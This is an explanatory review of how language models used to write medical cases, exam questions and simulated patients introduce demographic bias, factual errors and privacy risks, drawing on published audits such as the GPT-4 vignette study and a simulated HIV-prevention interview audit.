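# Bias, factual errors and privacy risks when language models are used to build medical curricula and assessments

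## How medical schools use language models to write teaching and test material

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or respond to text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, is the best-known example. Medical schools use LLMs to write patient cases and exam questions, play patients whom students interview, grade students and answer their questions. These uses risk bias, factual errors and loss of privacy. The patients in LLM-written cases may differ from the people who actually have the disease, and a fluent explanation may contain a medical error. When a teacher or student enters details about a real person, the software often sends them to a company outside the school.

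Most research on these risks consists of audits, in which experts look for faults in material that a model has written. Fewer studies test what learners do with the material, so it is often unclear whether a case that a cardiologist finds flawed would mislead a student. Some recommended remedies have not been tested at all.

### How a course is built

A medical course starts from learning objectives, short statements of what a student should be able to do by the end, such as "explain how a failing left ventricle causes breathlessness". Some teachers already use a language model at this stage. *Generative AI in Academic Medicine* (2025), a summary of two surveys by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), lists curriculum design, exam writing, simulation and tutoring among the uses that schools in the US and Canada report.

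Teachers then write material to meet the objectives, much of it cases. A vignette is a short written description of a patient, used in teaching or to open an exam question. A lecturer in the United Arab Emirates said in an interview for *AI Integration in Undergraduate Medical Education* that ChatGPT "is my assistant when writing problem-based cases".

An exam question, together with its answer options and answer key, is called an item, and the wrong options are called distractors. A distractor works only if it tempts students who don't know the answer, so good ones take time to write. A school in Ohio has a model generate practice questions with answers, according to AAMCNews' *AI in medical education*. The University of California, San Francisco gives students a tool that writes questions and flash cards from the school's own classes, according to AAMC reporting.

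Students also practise on simulated patients, which are actors or programs that play a patient. Many schools test the same skills in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students perform clinical tasks at a series of stations and receive a score on each. A language model can play the patient and converse directly with the student. In *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient vs a Human* (Yanagita and Uehara, 2026), 48 fifth-year students at Chiba University Hospital in Japan interviewed both a human and a text-based patient that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in random order. Two specialists scored the interviews, and the students did slightly better with the human (23.9 points against 22.7). They were about equally satisfied with both. Because the students typed to the program but spoke to the human, the way they communicated may also have affected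 the results. The study did not measure how the students later did with real patients.

### How a model produces text

A language model handles text in small pieces, usually words or parts of words. It uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for each piece that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training on large amounts of text, which *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* (Xu, Speakman and colleagues, 2026) describes as massive datasets of papers, books, websites and other writing. Developers then train the model further to give answers that people find useful.

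Nothing in that loop checks whether a sentence is true. A wrong dose can be a likely continuation because it appears in sentences much like those that give the right dose, or because old textbooks outnumber new ones in the training data. A hallucination is a fluent statement from a model that is false or has no source. Further training and retrieval both make hallucinations rarer. In retrieval, the model looks up passages in a chosen set of documents and answers from them.

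Choosing likely text also favours the typical patient. Suppose that 60 percent of the heart failure cases in the training text describe a man and 40 percent a woman. Software that always chose the most likely continuation would produce a man every time. Most products add some randomness, but often with a setting that still favours the more likely option. For example, if the software squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, the split changes from 60/40 to 69/31. The 60 percent is also a share of texts, which may be quite different from the share of patients.

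### One request, from prompt to classroom

A lecturer might ask a chatbot to "write a case of heart failure for second-year students." The request doesn't specify the patient, so the model supplies the details, such as a retired man of 68 with an old heart attack who gets breathless on the stairs and sleeps on three pillows. This is a reasonable case on its own, but if twenty lecturers make the same request and get nearly the same man, the problem is visible only by counting across many cases. Misrepresentation measures it as a group's share of model-written cases minus its share of real patients with the disease, in percentage points. For example, if men made up 75 percent of the cases and 55 percent of the patients, their misrepresentation would be plus 20 percentage points.

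Factual errors occur in the clinical details. The draft might describe a weakened heart muscle but give an ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat) of 60 percent, which is normal. Its treatment list might also follow guidelines that are ten years old. The lecturer could attach a current guideline and ask the model to work from it, which helps more with the outdated treatments than with the wrong ejection fraction.

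The lecturer might find the case bland, paste in a recent patient's discharge letter and ask for something more like that. If the chatbot is public, the letter leaves the hospital as soon as it is pasted, whatever the lecturer does with the result. The lecturer therefore has to de-identify the letter first, by removing or changing details so that nobody can readily recognise the patient. Deleting the name may not be enough if the letter mentions a rare disease and an unusual job. Students face the same temptation. Of the 157 ChatGPT users in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 33 had used it to help write clinical notes, although we can't know from that figure alone how many typed in a real patient's details.

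A school can offer a protected system instead, but only 30 percent of schools in a 2024 survey gave students secure access to an AI tool, according to AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025).

The lecturer's own reading is the main safeguard against the wrong ejection fraction, but automation bias weakens it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own knowledge or other evidence should overrule it. A lecturer who would circle that 60 percent in a student's essay may miss it in a polished case. The students who then get the case know less than the lecturer. Alazzawi and Lam (2026) interviewed 15 students for *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*, and the more junior ones found wrong answers hard to detect. One had stopped using ChatGPT for that reason, saying, "I don't want to be learning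 the wrong things". All 15 had used it often, including for exam-style questions, and in private study no lecturer reads the output first.

### What researchers have had models write

The broadest review of this work is *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, published by Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues in November 2026. They searched seven databases for studies published up to 10 May 2026 and found 72 in which a model wrote text-based cases, items or scenarios, 59 of them in medicine. A study can fall into more than one row below.

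| Aspect | What the studies did | Studies (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Multiple-choice items built on a case | 28 |
| | Vignettes or longer cases | 22 |
| | Simulation scenarios | 18 |
| Model | GPT-4 family | 40 |
| | GPT-3.5 family | 21 |
| | GPT-5 family | 2 |
| Input besides the prompt | None | 59 |
| | Textbook chapters or guidelines | 7 |
| | Examples or earlier cases | 6 |
| Evaluation | Expert review | 56 |
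| | Student assessment | 25 |
| | No formal evaluation | 10 |

Nearly all the prompts gave an instruction and some context, and 57 studies also specified a format. Only 15 studies split the task into a chain of prompts, and six gave the model worked examples.

In 59 of the studies in the table, researchers gave the model only a prompt, so the clinical content came from whatever the model had learned in training. Another study in the review, by Ananthanarayanan, used a more careful design that combined retrieval with a second round in which an AI critic sent drafts back for correction. The cases scored between 9.59 and 10 out of 10 for medical accuracy. This is promising, but Zouakia and colleagues list the study among those that stated neither how many experts took part nor how many cases they judged.

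Testing on students is rarer than the 25 in the table suggests. Eleven studies surveyed students' opinions, and eleven calculated how well the items separated stronger students from weaker ones. Only three tracked students' performance during teaching or compared it before and after. Opinion is a poor substitute for performance here. In a study by Farrag and colleagues, student satisfaction did not match experts' judgments of whether the material was accurate and safe. The expert panels were also small, with ten people or fewer in 42 studies.

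These models are also old by late-2026 standards. Teachers now use newer ones; the educators' association IAMSE, for example, has advertised a free workshop on writing simulation cases and multiple-choice questions with GPT-5. The error rates in the 72 studies therefore probably overstate what a current model would get wrong on the same prompts. It is less clear that a newer model would produce a more representative patient when the prompt doesn't describe one. The shortage of tests on students is unrelated to which model the researchers used.

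### What schools hope to gain

Medical schools use language models to write teaching material mostly to save time. A usable case has to be clinically coherent, fit the objectives and suit the students' level, and experts usually revise it more than once. *Comparative Outcomes of ChatGPT Versus Faculty-Facilitated Simulation Design by Medical Students* (Taniguchi, Myers and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of writing scenarios for a manikin, the full-size dummy on which students practise emergencies. At the University of Hawaii, student interest groups had written five scenarios with faculty help, on topics such as alcohol withdrawal and preeclampsia, over months of meetings and emails. Three second-year students with no design experience then wrote scenarios on the same five topics using ChatGPT 3.5 and no faculty help, taking a mean of 36.6 minutes and 5.8 prompts per scenario.

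Three outside physicians, who did not know which scenarios came from which group, scored all ten on a 20-item scale. The ChatGPT scenarios scored higher on materials and resources, the only significant difference in the physicians' scores.

The 37 minutes with ChatGPT can't be compared directly with the months the interest groups took, because the months are calendar time and nobody recorded the hours the groups worked. The ChatGPT group also started with the finished synopses and learning objectives of the earlier scenarios, so the interest groups had already done part of the thinking. The pilot still makes a good case that a model speeds up the first draft. It can't show that the drafts are equally good, because with only five pairs of scenarios and poor agreement among raters, it could have missed a sizeable difference in quality. The raters also judged the written plans, not sessions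 with students.

Simulated patients are also hard to supply because actors need rooms, coordination and money, according to OpenAI's *Practice Before the Stakes Are Real* (2026). It profiles Andrew O'Malley, who teaches medicine at the University of St Andrews and built a virtual patient so that his students could practise more often than the timetable allowed. OpenAI supplies the underlying model and so has an interest in the story, but few people who have organised an OSCE would dispute the need for rooms.

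### How many teachers and students use them

In a late 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, 88.7 percent of the US medical students who responded had used ChatGPT. Only about 2 percent of students at the participating schools replied, so the figure is weak evidence about US medical students overall. Figures from other countries are similar. Ninomiya, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Current Status of Generative Artificial Intelligence Utilization in Medical Education*, found 82.1 percent among medical, nursing and other health students at Oita University in Japan in spring 2025. *Self-reported artificial intelligence use, knowledge, and perceptions among undergraduate medical students* (2026) reports 92.45 percent at a university in Peru.

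Counts of students who have ever used AI tools include those who tried one once, so frequency of use is the better measure. *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students* reports that AI tools took up between 16 and 24 percent of study time, based on diaries kept by students on two US campuses in spring 2025. *Integrating generative AI into physiotherapy education* reports that daily use in one physiotherapy programme rose from 13 percent of respondents in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025.

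Most teachers surveyed at Oita and at a public institution in California had also used generative AI. At Oita the share was 73.4 percent, and they used it mainly for routine administration. Among teaching staff at the Californian institution it was 91.1 percent in early 2025, according to *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and use in teaching and training healthcare professionals*. Information on what teachers use it for is harder to find, but *Faculty Perspectives on AI Integration in Anatomy Education* reports on a small sample of 30 anatomy teachers in the United Arab Emirates. Nineteen had used it to write quiz or exam questions, 15 to draft slides, handouts and similar material, and eight to help with grading or scoring guides. Training was much rarer than use in two of these samples. Only 7.9 percent of the Californian respondents, staff and students together, had received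 formal training in generative AI, and 31.6 percent of the US medical students surveyed by Xu and colleagues had encountered AI in their medical curriculum.

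## Who the patients are in model-written cases

Few people check which patients are missing from model-written cases. *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, for example, reports on a course that used such cases without systematically checking them for demographic bias. Of the 72 studies that Zouakia and colleagues reviewed, only three compared the patients in the cases with real figures for the disease.

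### The GPT-4 study

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) devised the method that most later audits copy. They asked GPT-4 to write a short description of a patient with each of 18 diagnoses. Some of these diseases, such as COVID-19, are about equally common across groups. Others, such as multiple sclerosis, have known biological links to sex or ancestry, and still others, such as tuberculosis, have a real or supposed link to poverty or place. For each disease, the team ran ten differently worded prompts 100 times each and compared the race and gender of the resulting 1,000 patients with published US figures. A sample of that size is large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 7 percentage points.

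Sarcoidosis is a disease in which clumps of inflammatory cells form in the lungs and other organs. GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of 1,000 sarcoidosis cases, a woman in 835 and a Black woman in 810. Black people and women do get sarcoidosis more often, so the skew is in the right direction. But only 34 cases had a patient of any other race, and a student who learned the disease from this set might not think of it in a white man with a lingering cough.

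GPT-4 exaggerated other real differences. Multiple sclerosis is more common in women, and women made up 928 of the 970 cases that stated a gender. For diseases that affect men and women about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, the model more often made the patient a man. It wrote too few Hispanic and Asian patients overall, but too many with hepatitis B and tuberculosis, which are stereotypically associated with these groups.

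Telling the model where the teacher works did not solve the problem. Zack and colleagues added "I am a medical educator in [country]" to the prompt. Naming the US changed little, but naming Canada or Norway raised the share of white patients for most diseases, even though Canada's population is more racially diverse than that of the US, according to the paper. A lecturer in Toronto therefore can't assume that mentioning Canada will produce cases that reflect the patients in a Toronto clinic.

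### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which improves its results on many medical tests. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the GPT-4 study with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. For each of the same 18 diseases, they again ran ten prompts 100 times on each model, producing 36,000 vignettes. They measured misrepresentation, the gap between the cases and real patients.

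In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 made 901 of 1,000 heart failure patients male (90.1 percent), whereas about 50 percent of real patients are male. GPT-4 therefore overrepresented men by about 40 percentage points and underrepresented women by the same amount. At that rate, a student who worked through 20 cases would see 18 men and two women, instead of ten of each.

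Docking and colleagues did this subtraction for every group and disease, then took each group's median across the 18 diseases. The table shows these medians in percentage points, with the lowest and highest values for any disease in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
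| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

The team considered a gap of more than 20 points large enough to matter in practice. At least one racial group had a gap that large in 14 of the 18 diseases with o3-mini and in 16 with DeepSeek-R1. For gender, the counts were 10 and 12.

The small figures for Asian patients are misleading, because a small group can't lose many percentage points. If 6 percent of the real patients with a disease were Asian, a misrepresentation of −4.6 points would leave 1.4 percent in the cases, so more than three quarters of the Asian patients would be missing. The categories also leave out Native American, multiracial, nonbinary and transgender patients, and they treat "Hispanic" as a race.

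Docking and colleagues read the intermediate reasoning steps DeepSeek-R1 produced for 20 vignettes. The model chose the patient on the grounds that the disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without citing figures. This fits a fairly innocent explanation, that a model asked for a case produces the textbook patient. The team also suggests that spelling out the association between disease and group may strengthen it, which would explain why reasoning models did no better.

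Twenty traces is a small sample, though, and a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what drives its output. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) altered the signal for a patient's race inside two of Google's Gemma-2 models. This changed the models' judgments about the patient, but none of the written reasoning mentioned race.

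Reasoning did not fix the problem, but it is less certain that it made things worse. The reasoning models' results look worse than those of GPT-4, whose median misrepresentation of Black patients was +15 points and which passed the 20-point mark in 12 of 18 diseases for race and 12 for gender. However, Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the 2024 data and did not run GPT-4 again alongside the new models. Their prompts also named the US, which the main GPT-4 prompts did not. They argue that this should have helped the new models match US data, so the comparison, if anything, favors them. That is reasonable, but the difference in prompts probably matters little, since naming the US had barely changed GPT-4's patients.

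### Heart disease, and patients in other countries

There is some evidence of progress between models. Krieger and colleagues had GPT-4 and the later GPT-4o each write 15,000 cases across 15 heart and circulatory conditions. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of the conditions, by a mean of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o over-represented men in 11, by a mean of 19 points, and women in the other four, by a mean of 17. GPT-4o was closer to reality overall but still made some large errors. For example, 927 of its 1,000 heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61 percent of real patients.

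The real figures in this study came from national US datasets, one of which samples hospital stays. Hospital data cover people ill enough to be admitted, so a school that trains general practitioners might want a different baseline. The choice of baseline could change a result by a few points but could hardly explain a 30-point gap.

Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, ran a simpler test at the University of St Andrews. They asked two small, cheap OpenAI models for 250 UK patients each, without naming a disease or giving instructions about demographics, and compared the results with the 2021 census for England and Wales. The newer model, which they call GPT-4-mini, made 232 of its 250 patients men, named 186 of them John, and produced only nine different full names. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better, with 104 names and a cohort that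 was 65 percent male.

The patients' ages were further from the census figures. Neither model wrote a patient younger than 25 or older than 56, although more than half the population of England and Wales is either under 25 or at least 60. Comparison with the census also understates the lack of older patients, because people who see doctors are older on average than the general population.

The result for ethnicity is weaker. Veenhuizen and O'Malley ran GPT-3.5's names through a tool that estimates ethnicity from census records. The tool classed 74.4 percent of the patients as White British, the same share as in the census, and none as Asian or Black, groups that make up 12.7 percent of the population. But many Black British people have names like John Smith, and the tool will tend to count them as white. The tool could not give an estimate for GPT-4-mini because nine names were too few.

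Chinese models have some of the same faults. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, analysed 8,289 cases of hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B written by three of these models. The models over-represented men overall, and Baidu's Ernie had the strongest bias. Ernie's hypertension patients were 79 percent male, compared with 42 percent in national data.

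Social class varied much more from model to model. In national data, 79.5 percent of Chinese hypertension patients were in the low-education group, compared with 91 percent of Ernie's and 18 percent of those written by Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen also wrote about twice the true share of ethnic minority patients with hypertension, while a third model, Baichuan, wrote none. A school that switches models may therefore replace one skew with a different one.

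A recent audit, *Evaluating AI-Generated Geriatric Case Studies for Interprofessional Education*, found a much better balance in 50 cases about older adults from five AI platforms, with 26 women and 24 men of varied race and ethnicity. None of the patients was identified as gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, and none was Native American. Most cases also lacked information about income and insurance, which can decide whether a patient takes a prescribed drug. The sample is small, and the split slightly underrepresents women, who outnumber men in old age, but it suggests that models don't default to men for every kind of request.

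### Pictures of patients

Teachers can also ask an image generator for a picture to go with the case. These pictures tend to show too few dark-skinned patients, the opposite of the skew in text. In an earlier study that Veenhuizen and O'Malley summarise, O'Malley and colleagues asked two widely used generators, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, for pictures of people with psoriasis. Only 1 percent of the DALL·E 3 images showed darker skin.

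*Through a Glass Darkly* (Andrew and Montalbano, 2025) compared AI-generated text and pictures for the same inherited diseases. ChatGPT's first vignettes of sickle cell anaemia all described African American patients. Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, asked for a "patient with" the disease, showed someone of African descent in 25 percent of its images. Adding the word "standard" before "patient" raised the figure to 100 percent. These percentages are rough because the sample had only a few images per disease and the raters judged ancestry by eye.

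Veenhuizen and O'Malley also saw no obesity, tattoos, piercings or unusual hairstyles in the portraits they generated for their 18 most common patient names. Obesity can be a clinical sign that doctors need to recognise, so its absence matters for teaching as well as fairness.

Textbooks also show too little dark skin, so the generators may have learned this bias from them. There is a little evidence that this affects diagnosis. In a 2022 pilot study by Ilic and colleagues, cited by Veenhuizen and O'Malley, medical illustrations showing a wider range of people improved the identification of conditions on dark skin. The study did not involve AI images, but it is one of the few sources of evidence on how viewers use such material.

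### Asking the model for a better mix

Zack and colleagues tried two kinds of instruction to make the patients in GPT-4's cases more representative. When they told it to consider how common the disease is in each group, the patients' demographics hardly changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it over-represented women and Black patients in every disease, regardless of how common the disease actually was in those groups.

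Both failures make sense, because the model writes each case separately and favours the most likely patient every time. To match a disease in which 40 percent of patients are men, it would have to choose a man at random in about 40 of every 100 cases, without seeing the others. An instruction to avoid bias doesn't specify a proportion and pushes every case in the same direction.

Later models have the same problem. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 each write 100 cases for each of ten diseases. They instructed the models to assign race according to real US distributions and to avoid stereotypes. The racial mix of patients still differed significantly from the real figures for all five models and all ten diseases. GPT-4.1 came closest and Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest off.

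The study had no comparison group without the instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction helped a little, did nothing or did harm. The models it tested are among the newest in any of the prevalence audits, but they date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

Andrew and Montalbano asked ChatGPT (the free version 3.5) for vignettes of five inherited conditions, and every patient came from the group that textbooks associate with the disease. They then asked how common the disease was outside that group and had the model write new vignettes based on its answer. The African American share of the sickle cell cases fell from 100 to 25 percent. For beta-thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia, the share of Mediterranean patients fell from 100 percent to zero.

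The more diverse set of vignettes was less accurate. The paper gives the rate of sickle cell disease as 1 in 350 among African American newborns and 1 in 2,070 among all US newborns. If about 14 percent of newborns are African American, they account for 0.14 × 2,070 / 350, or roughly 83 percent of cases. The share of African American patients was thus about 17 percentage points too high in the first set of vignettes and about 58 points too low in the "corrected" set.

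Ahsan and Wallace compared a sentence in the prompt asking the model to avoid stereotypes with a more invasive method. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to find one that responds to mentions of Black identity, and switched it off while the model wrote. With no intervention, the smaller Gemma-2 model made 88 percent of its patients with cocaine abuse Black. The added sentence reduced this to 64 percent, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46 percent. For fibroids, which are benign growths in the womb, the larger model's share of Black patients fell from 99 percent to 84 percent with the added sentence and 73 percent with the feature off.

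The study counted any fall as an improvement and did not compare the results with the true shares, so 46 percent might still be too high or already too low. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a lecturer using a chatbot doesn't have.

More specific prompts may do better. O'Malley and colleagues reduced the skew in their psoriasis images by writing real-world demographics into the prompt. Zouakia and colleagues describe a study by Sridharan and a co-author in which explicit criteria for inclusiveness seemed to produce more varied cases. Docking and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving the model the cases it has already written so that it can identify which kinds of patients are missing.

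### Choosing the patient before the model writes

A teacher can also choose the patients instead of leaving that choice to the model. The school would first decide what mix of patients it wants for each disease. Someone would then list patients who fit that mix, such as a woman of 72 and a man of 45, and put one in each prompt. The model would write only the clinical story.

For a small set of cases, a fixed quota works better than a random draw. If a program flips a coin for the sex of each of 20 patients, about a quarter of the time one sex will have seven patients or fewer. A quota of ten of each sex avoids this.

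The method is practical on a large scale. In *PsychBench*, Keough (2026) had four models write 28,800 mental health profiles spread over 120 demographic groups. But none of the audits here tested it as a remedy in a medical course. It would almost certainly fix the demographic mix, since the model no longer determines it, but the rest of the case is harder to fix. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) makes a similar point about invented survey respondents: even a perfect demographic mix gives biased results if the people within each group answer unlike real members of it.

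A patient's demographic label may change the other details a model writes in a medical case. Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the feature for Black identity in two models and asked them whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger. Strengthening the matching feature for white identity changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. This intervention is artificial and much cruder than typing "a Black woman of 60" into a prompt, but it shows what associations the models hold.

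Krieger and colleagues found a subtler effect when they changed only the gender in 50 real heart patients' notes and asked GPT-4o for the ten most likely diagnoses. Its accuracy differed significantly between the male and female versions in 11 cases, and was lower for the woman in eight of them and for the man in three. In a case of abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, the correct diagnosis ranked 6.23 on average for the man and 9.11 for the woman. Most of the differences were smaller.

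A lecturer who specifies the patient's sex and then asks for a list of likely diagnoses could therefore get different lists for a man and a woman with the same symptoms. The lecturer can easily check for this by running the request once for each sex and seeing whether any difference has a medical reason.

### Whether a teaching case should be typical

Many teachers would object that a case is supposed to be typical, because a second-year student has to learn the usual picture of a disease before the exceptions. On this view, a Black woman with sarcoidosis is a good example, and nobody asked the model for a random sample of patients. The audits do measure the model against a standard that was mostly missing from their prompts.

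This is a fair defence of one sarcoidosis case. It works less well for heart failure, where about half of real patients are women, so a man is no more typical than a woman. Breathlessness, swollen ankles and the course of the illness make a first heart failure case typical, and a woman can have all of these.

Using the most typical patient is defensible in a single case, but not in every case in a bank. Suppose 60 percent of patients with a disease are women. If a bank of 20 cases about the disease always uses the most typical patient, it contains 20 women and no men, whereas a representative bank would have 12 women and eight men. Together, the cases give a false impression of who gets the disease, and Zack and colleagues doubt that clinicians who see only single cases would always notice.

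A related objection is that human authors are no better. *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes* (Lee, Gilliland and colleagues, 2022) provides the longest comparison. It compares 278 vignettes used at the University of North Carolina in 2015–16 with 983 from an earlier study at the University of Minnesota in 1996–98. Men outnumbered women in both sets, but only by 146 to 127 in North Carolina and 526 to 416 in Minnesota.

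The gaps can be bigger within a single disease than in these totals. The Minnesota study found that women were under-represented in human-written cases of hypertension, heart attack and heart failure. GPT-4 later made the same kind of mistake with heart disease.

Human authors can also avoid the male skew. *Beyond bikini medicine* counted 591 cases in one preclinical curriculum and found 298 women and 235 men. The patients ranged from newborns to people over 65, and 93 were under 18. The two small models in the St Andrews test wrote no patients under 25. This may be partly because a curriculum draws on many authors' ideas about patients, whereas one model with one prompt keeps repeating the same few.

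The comparison is much harder to make for race, because human authors usually leave it out. In North Carolina, 213 of the 278 vignettes did not state the patient's race. Of the 65 that did, 42 had a white patient, 22 a Black patient and one a patient of another race. About a third of these patients were therefore Black, compared with 22 percent of the state's population. The prompts in the GPT-4 study, by contrast, required demographic information every time. The audits show that models misrepresent race when they have to state it, but nobody gave human authors the same instruction, so the audits can't establish whether models do this more than human authors would.

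A school could tell the model to leave race out too. Cases often mention race unnecessarily. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a question bank for the US licensing exam that found no clear reason for mentioning race in 412 of the 455 cases that did so. Leaving race out also gives a model fewer chances to bring in debunked racial formulas. But Lee and colleagues suspect that readers then assume the patient belongs to the majority group, and that students take the omission to mean a patient's background doesn't matter to care. Their own study did not test either idea on students.

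Matching real prevalence is a sensible default for a case bank, but a school may have good reasons to depart from it. It might want extra cases of heart attack in women, because doctors more often miss the diagnosis in them, or extra rashes on dark skin, because textbooks show so few. By contrast, when instructed to avoid bias, GPT-4 added women and Black patients to cases of every disease alike. A school that wants more women among its heart attack cases can write the number into its list of patients, where colleagues who disagree can see it and challenge it.

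## Stereotypes in simulated patients that talk with students

A teacher can read a written case before any student sees it, but a simulated patient that runs on a language model produces new text in every conversation, so nobody can approve all of it in advance.

### How a model plays a patient

Most of these simulations start with a case script that covers who the patient is, their symptoms and medical history, and perhaps some habits and worries. A model then receives the script with an instruction to play the patient, and replies to each of the student's questions. People write many of the scripts, but models can write them too.

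CARE, a practice tool for a psychotherapy course, uses models both to write simulated patients and to play them. According to *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), CARE's developers gave a model the course readings and assignments and had it draft patients to match each week's topic, because drafting them by hand would have taken a teaching assistant a lot of work. A voice version of GPT-4o then played the patients, following instructions such as to respond hesitantly to encouragement. The developers tested the patients in five-to-ten-minute conversations and adjusted them, partly to make them more consistent with the patient's gender and age.

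A model can introduce stereotypes when it writes a simulated patient's script, as it does in written cases. Developers can also deliberately link a patient's background to behaviour. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a patient simulator in which patients short of money often resist expensive treatment and highly educated patients prefer evidence-based medicine. That simulator trains a medical model, but a school could easily write the same rules into scripts for students.

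Stereotypes can also enter during the role-play, because no script covers everything a student might ask. If the script describes a gay man of 30 with a sore throat and the student asks how much he drinks, the model has to make up an answer, which the teacher who approved the script never sees. Everything in the prompt, including the patient's age and sexual orientation, affects which answer is likely.

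A student who simply asks a chatbot to play a patient leaves both steps to the model. *Combating gender bias in generative large language models*, a project at the University of St Andrews, tested a prompt that a student might use to practise history taking with GPT-4. In most scenarios, the patients' gender mix differed significantly from the expected mix.

### An audit of HIV-prevention interviews

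Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that people take to avoid catching HIV. Whether someone needs it depends largely on their sexual partners, condom use and needle sharing, so a doctor has to ask about these. Bunting, Feinstein and colleagues (2022) note in *Assumptions about patients seeking PrEP* that US doctors prescribe it less than needed, with significant disparities between Black and white people.

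In September 2026, researchers posted an audit of simulated PrEP interviews on the medical preprint site medRxiv. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers varied six demographic facts about the patient, which gave 216 combinations, and ran 4,320 conversations, an average of 20 per combination. They used a fixed set of questions, so differences between patients could not come from what the interviewer asked.

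The model included anal sex in 100 percent of the cases about gay men, 83 percent of those about bisexual men and 3 percent of those about heterosexual men. Sexual behaviour does differ between these groups, and a realistic set of patients should reflect that, but the model left almost no variation within the groups. A student who guessed from the man's orientation instead of asking would be right about every gay man and 97 percent of the heterosexual men. Practice with these patients therefore gives students little reason to ask, although the interview is supposed to teach them to do so.

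The six demographic facts together explained 32 percent of the variance in a combined measure of sexual risk. The patient's education alone explained 59 percent of the variance in socioeconomic status. Neither figure proves bias by itself, because risk varies between real groups and real people's education and income are correlated. The figures for sexual behaviour are stronger evidence of bias, because no large group of real people is as uniform as the gay men in these cases.

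The researchers also looked at nine answers that the model had to improvise. Demographics predicted five of them when the model played patients from its own scripts, and two when it used control cases. If the control cases kept the script the same for every patient, as the name suggests, then much of the bias in the improvised answers came from the scripts and some came from the role-play. This count is crude, though, because it treats large and barely detectable effects alike.

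The audit covered one medical scenario, so its numbers may not apply to others, such as a patient with chest pain. It also measured only the model's output and did not test students. Yesil argues that trainees will learn to link risk with identity instead of behaviour. That is plausible, but showing it would take an experiment in which some students practise with stereotyped patients, others practise with varied ones, and both groups then interview the same new people.

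### When two biases cancel out

The audit found that the model's scripts gave women higher alcohol use, but in the role-play the model portrayed women as drinking less. The two biases cancelled out in the full simulation.

For example, suppose the scripts give men seven drinks a week and women nine, but during the role-play the model subtracts two from the number in each woman's script. Men and women then both report seven drinks. Someone who checked only the conversations would conclude that the simulator treats men and women alike.

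The balance may be good enough for the student, who hears only the conversation, but it is accidental, and an improvement to either step would upset it. If a teacher replaced the model's scripts with careful ones in which men and women both have seven drinks, the women would report five, so correcting a real fault in the scripts would make the simulation worse.

The script may also serve as the answer key. If software scores the encounter against a script that lists nine drinks, a student who correctly records the seven the patient reported could lose a mark.

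### Believable patients, unrealistic populations

As with written cases, each simulated patient can be believable while the whole set is skewed. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, checked both the individual patients and the set, using the 28,800 PsychBench profiles. These came from four fairly cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7. The models received a short description of a person's race, gender identity, income level and relationship status, and filled in psychiatric questionnaires as that person. They did not hold conversations, so the test is closer to the script step than to the role-play.

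The main questionnaire was the PHQ-8, which has eight questions about symptoms of depression and is scored from 0 to 24. A score of 10 is a common threshold for considering treatment. Keough compared the models' answers with those US adults gave in NHANES, a national health survey, mostly between 2005 and 2018.

The patients made sense individually. A diagnosis of depression requires either low mood or loss of interest, so a patient with a high score should have at least one of them. Only 2.68 percent of the high-scoring patients had neither symptom, against 10.4 percent expected by chance. However, the patients were far from realistic as a population. The table covers only cisgender patients, those whose gender matches their sex at birth, because the survey can't identify transgender adults.

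| Measure | Simulated patients | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 to 4 | about 27% | 77.1% |
| Score of 5 to 9 | 55.3% | 15.4% |
| Score of 10 or more | 18.2% | 7.5% |
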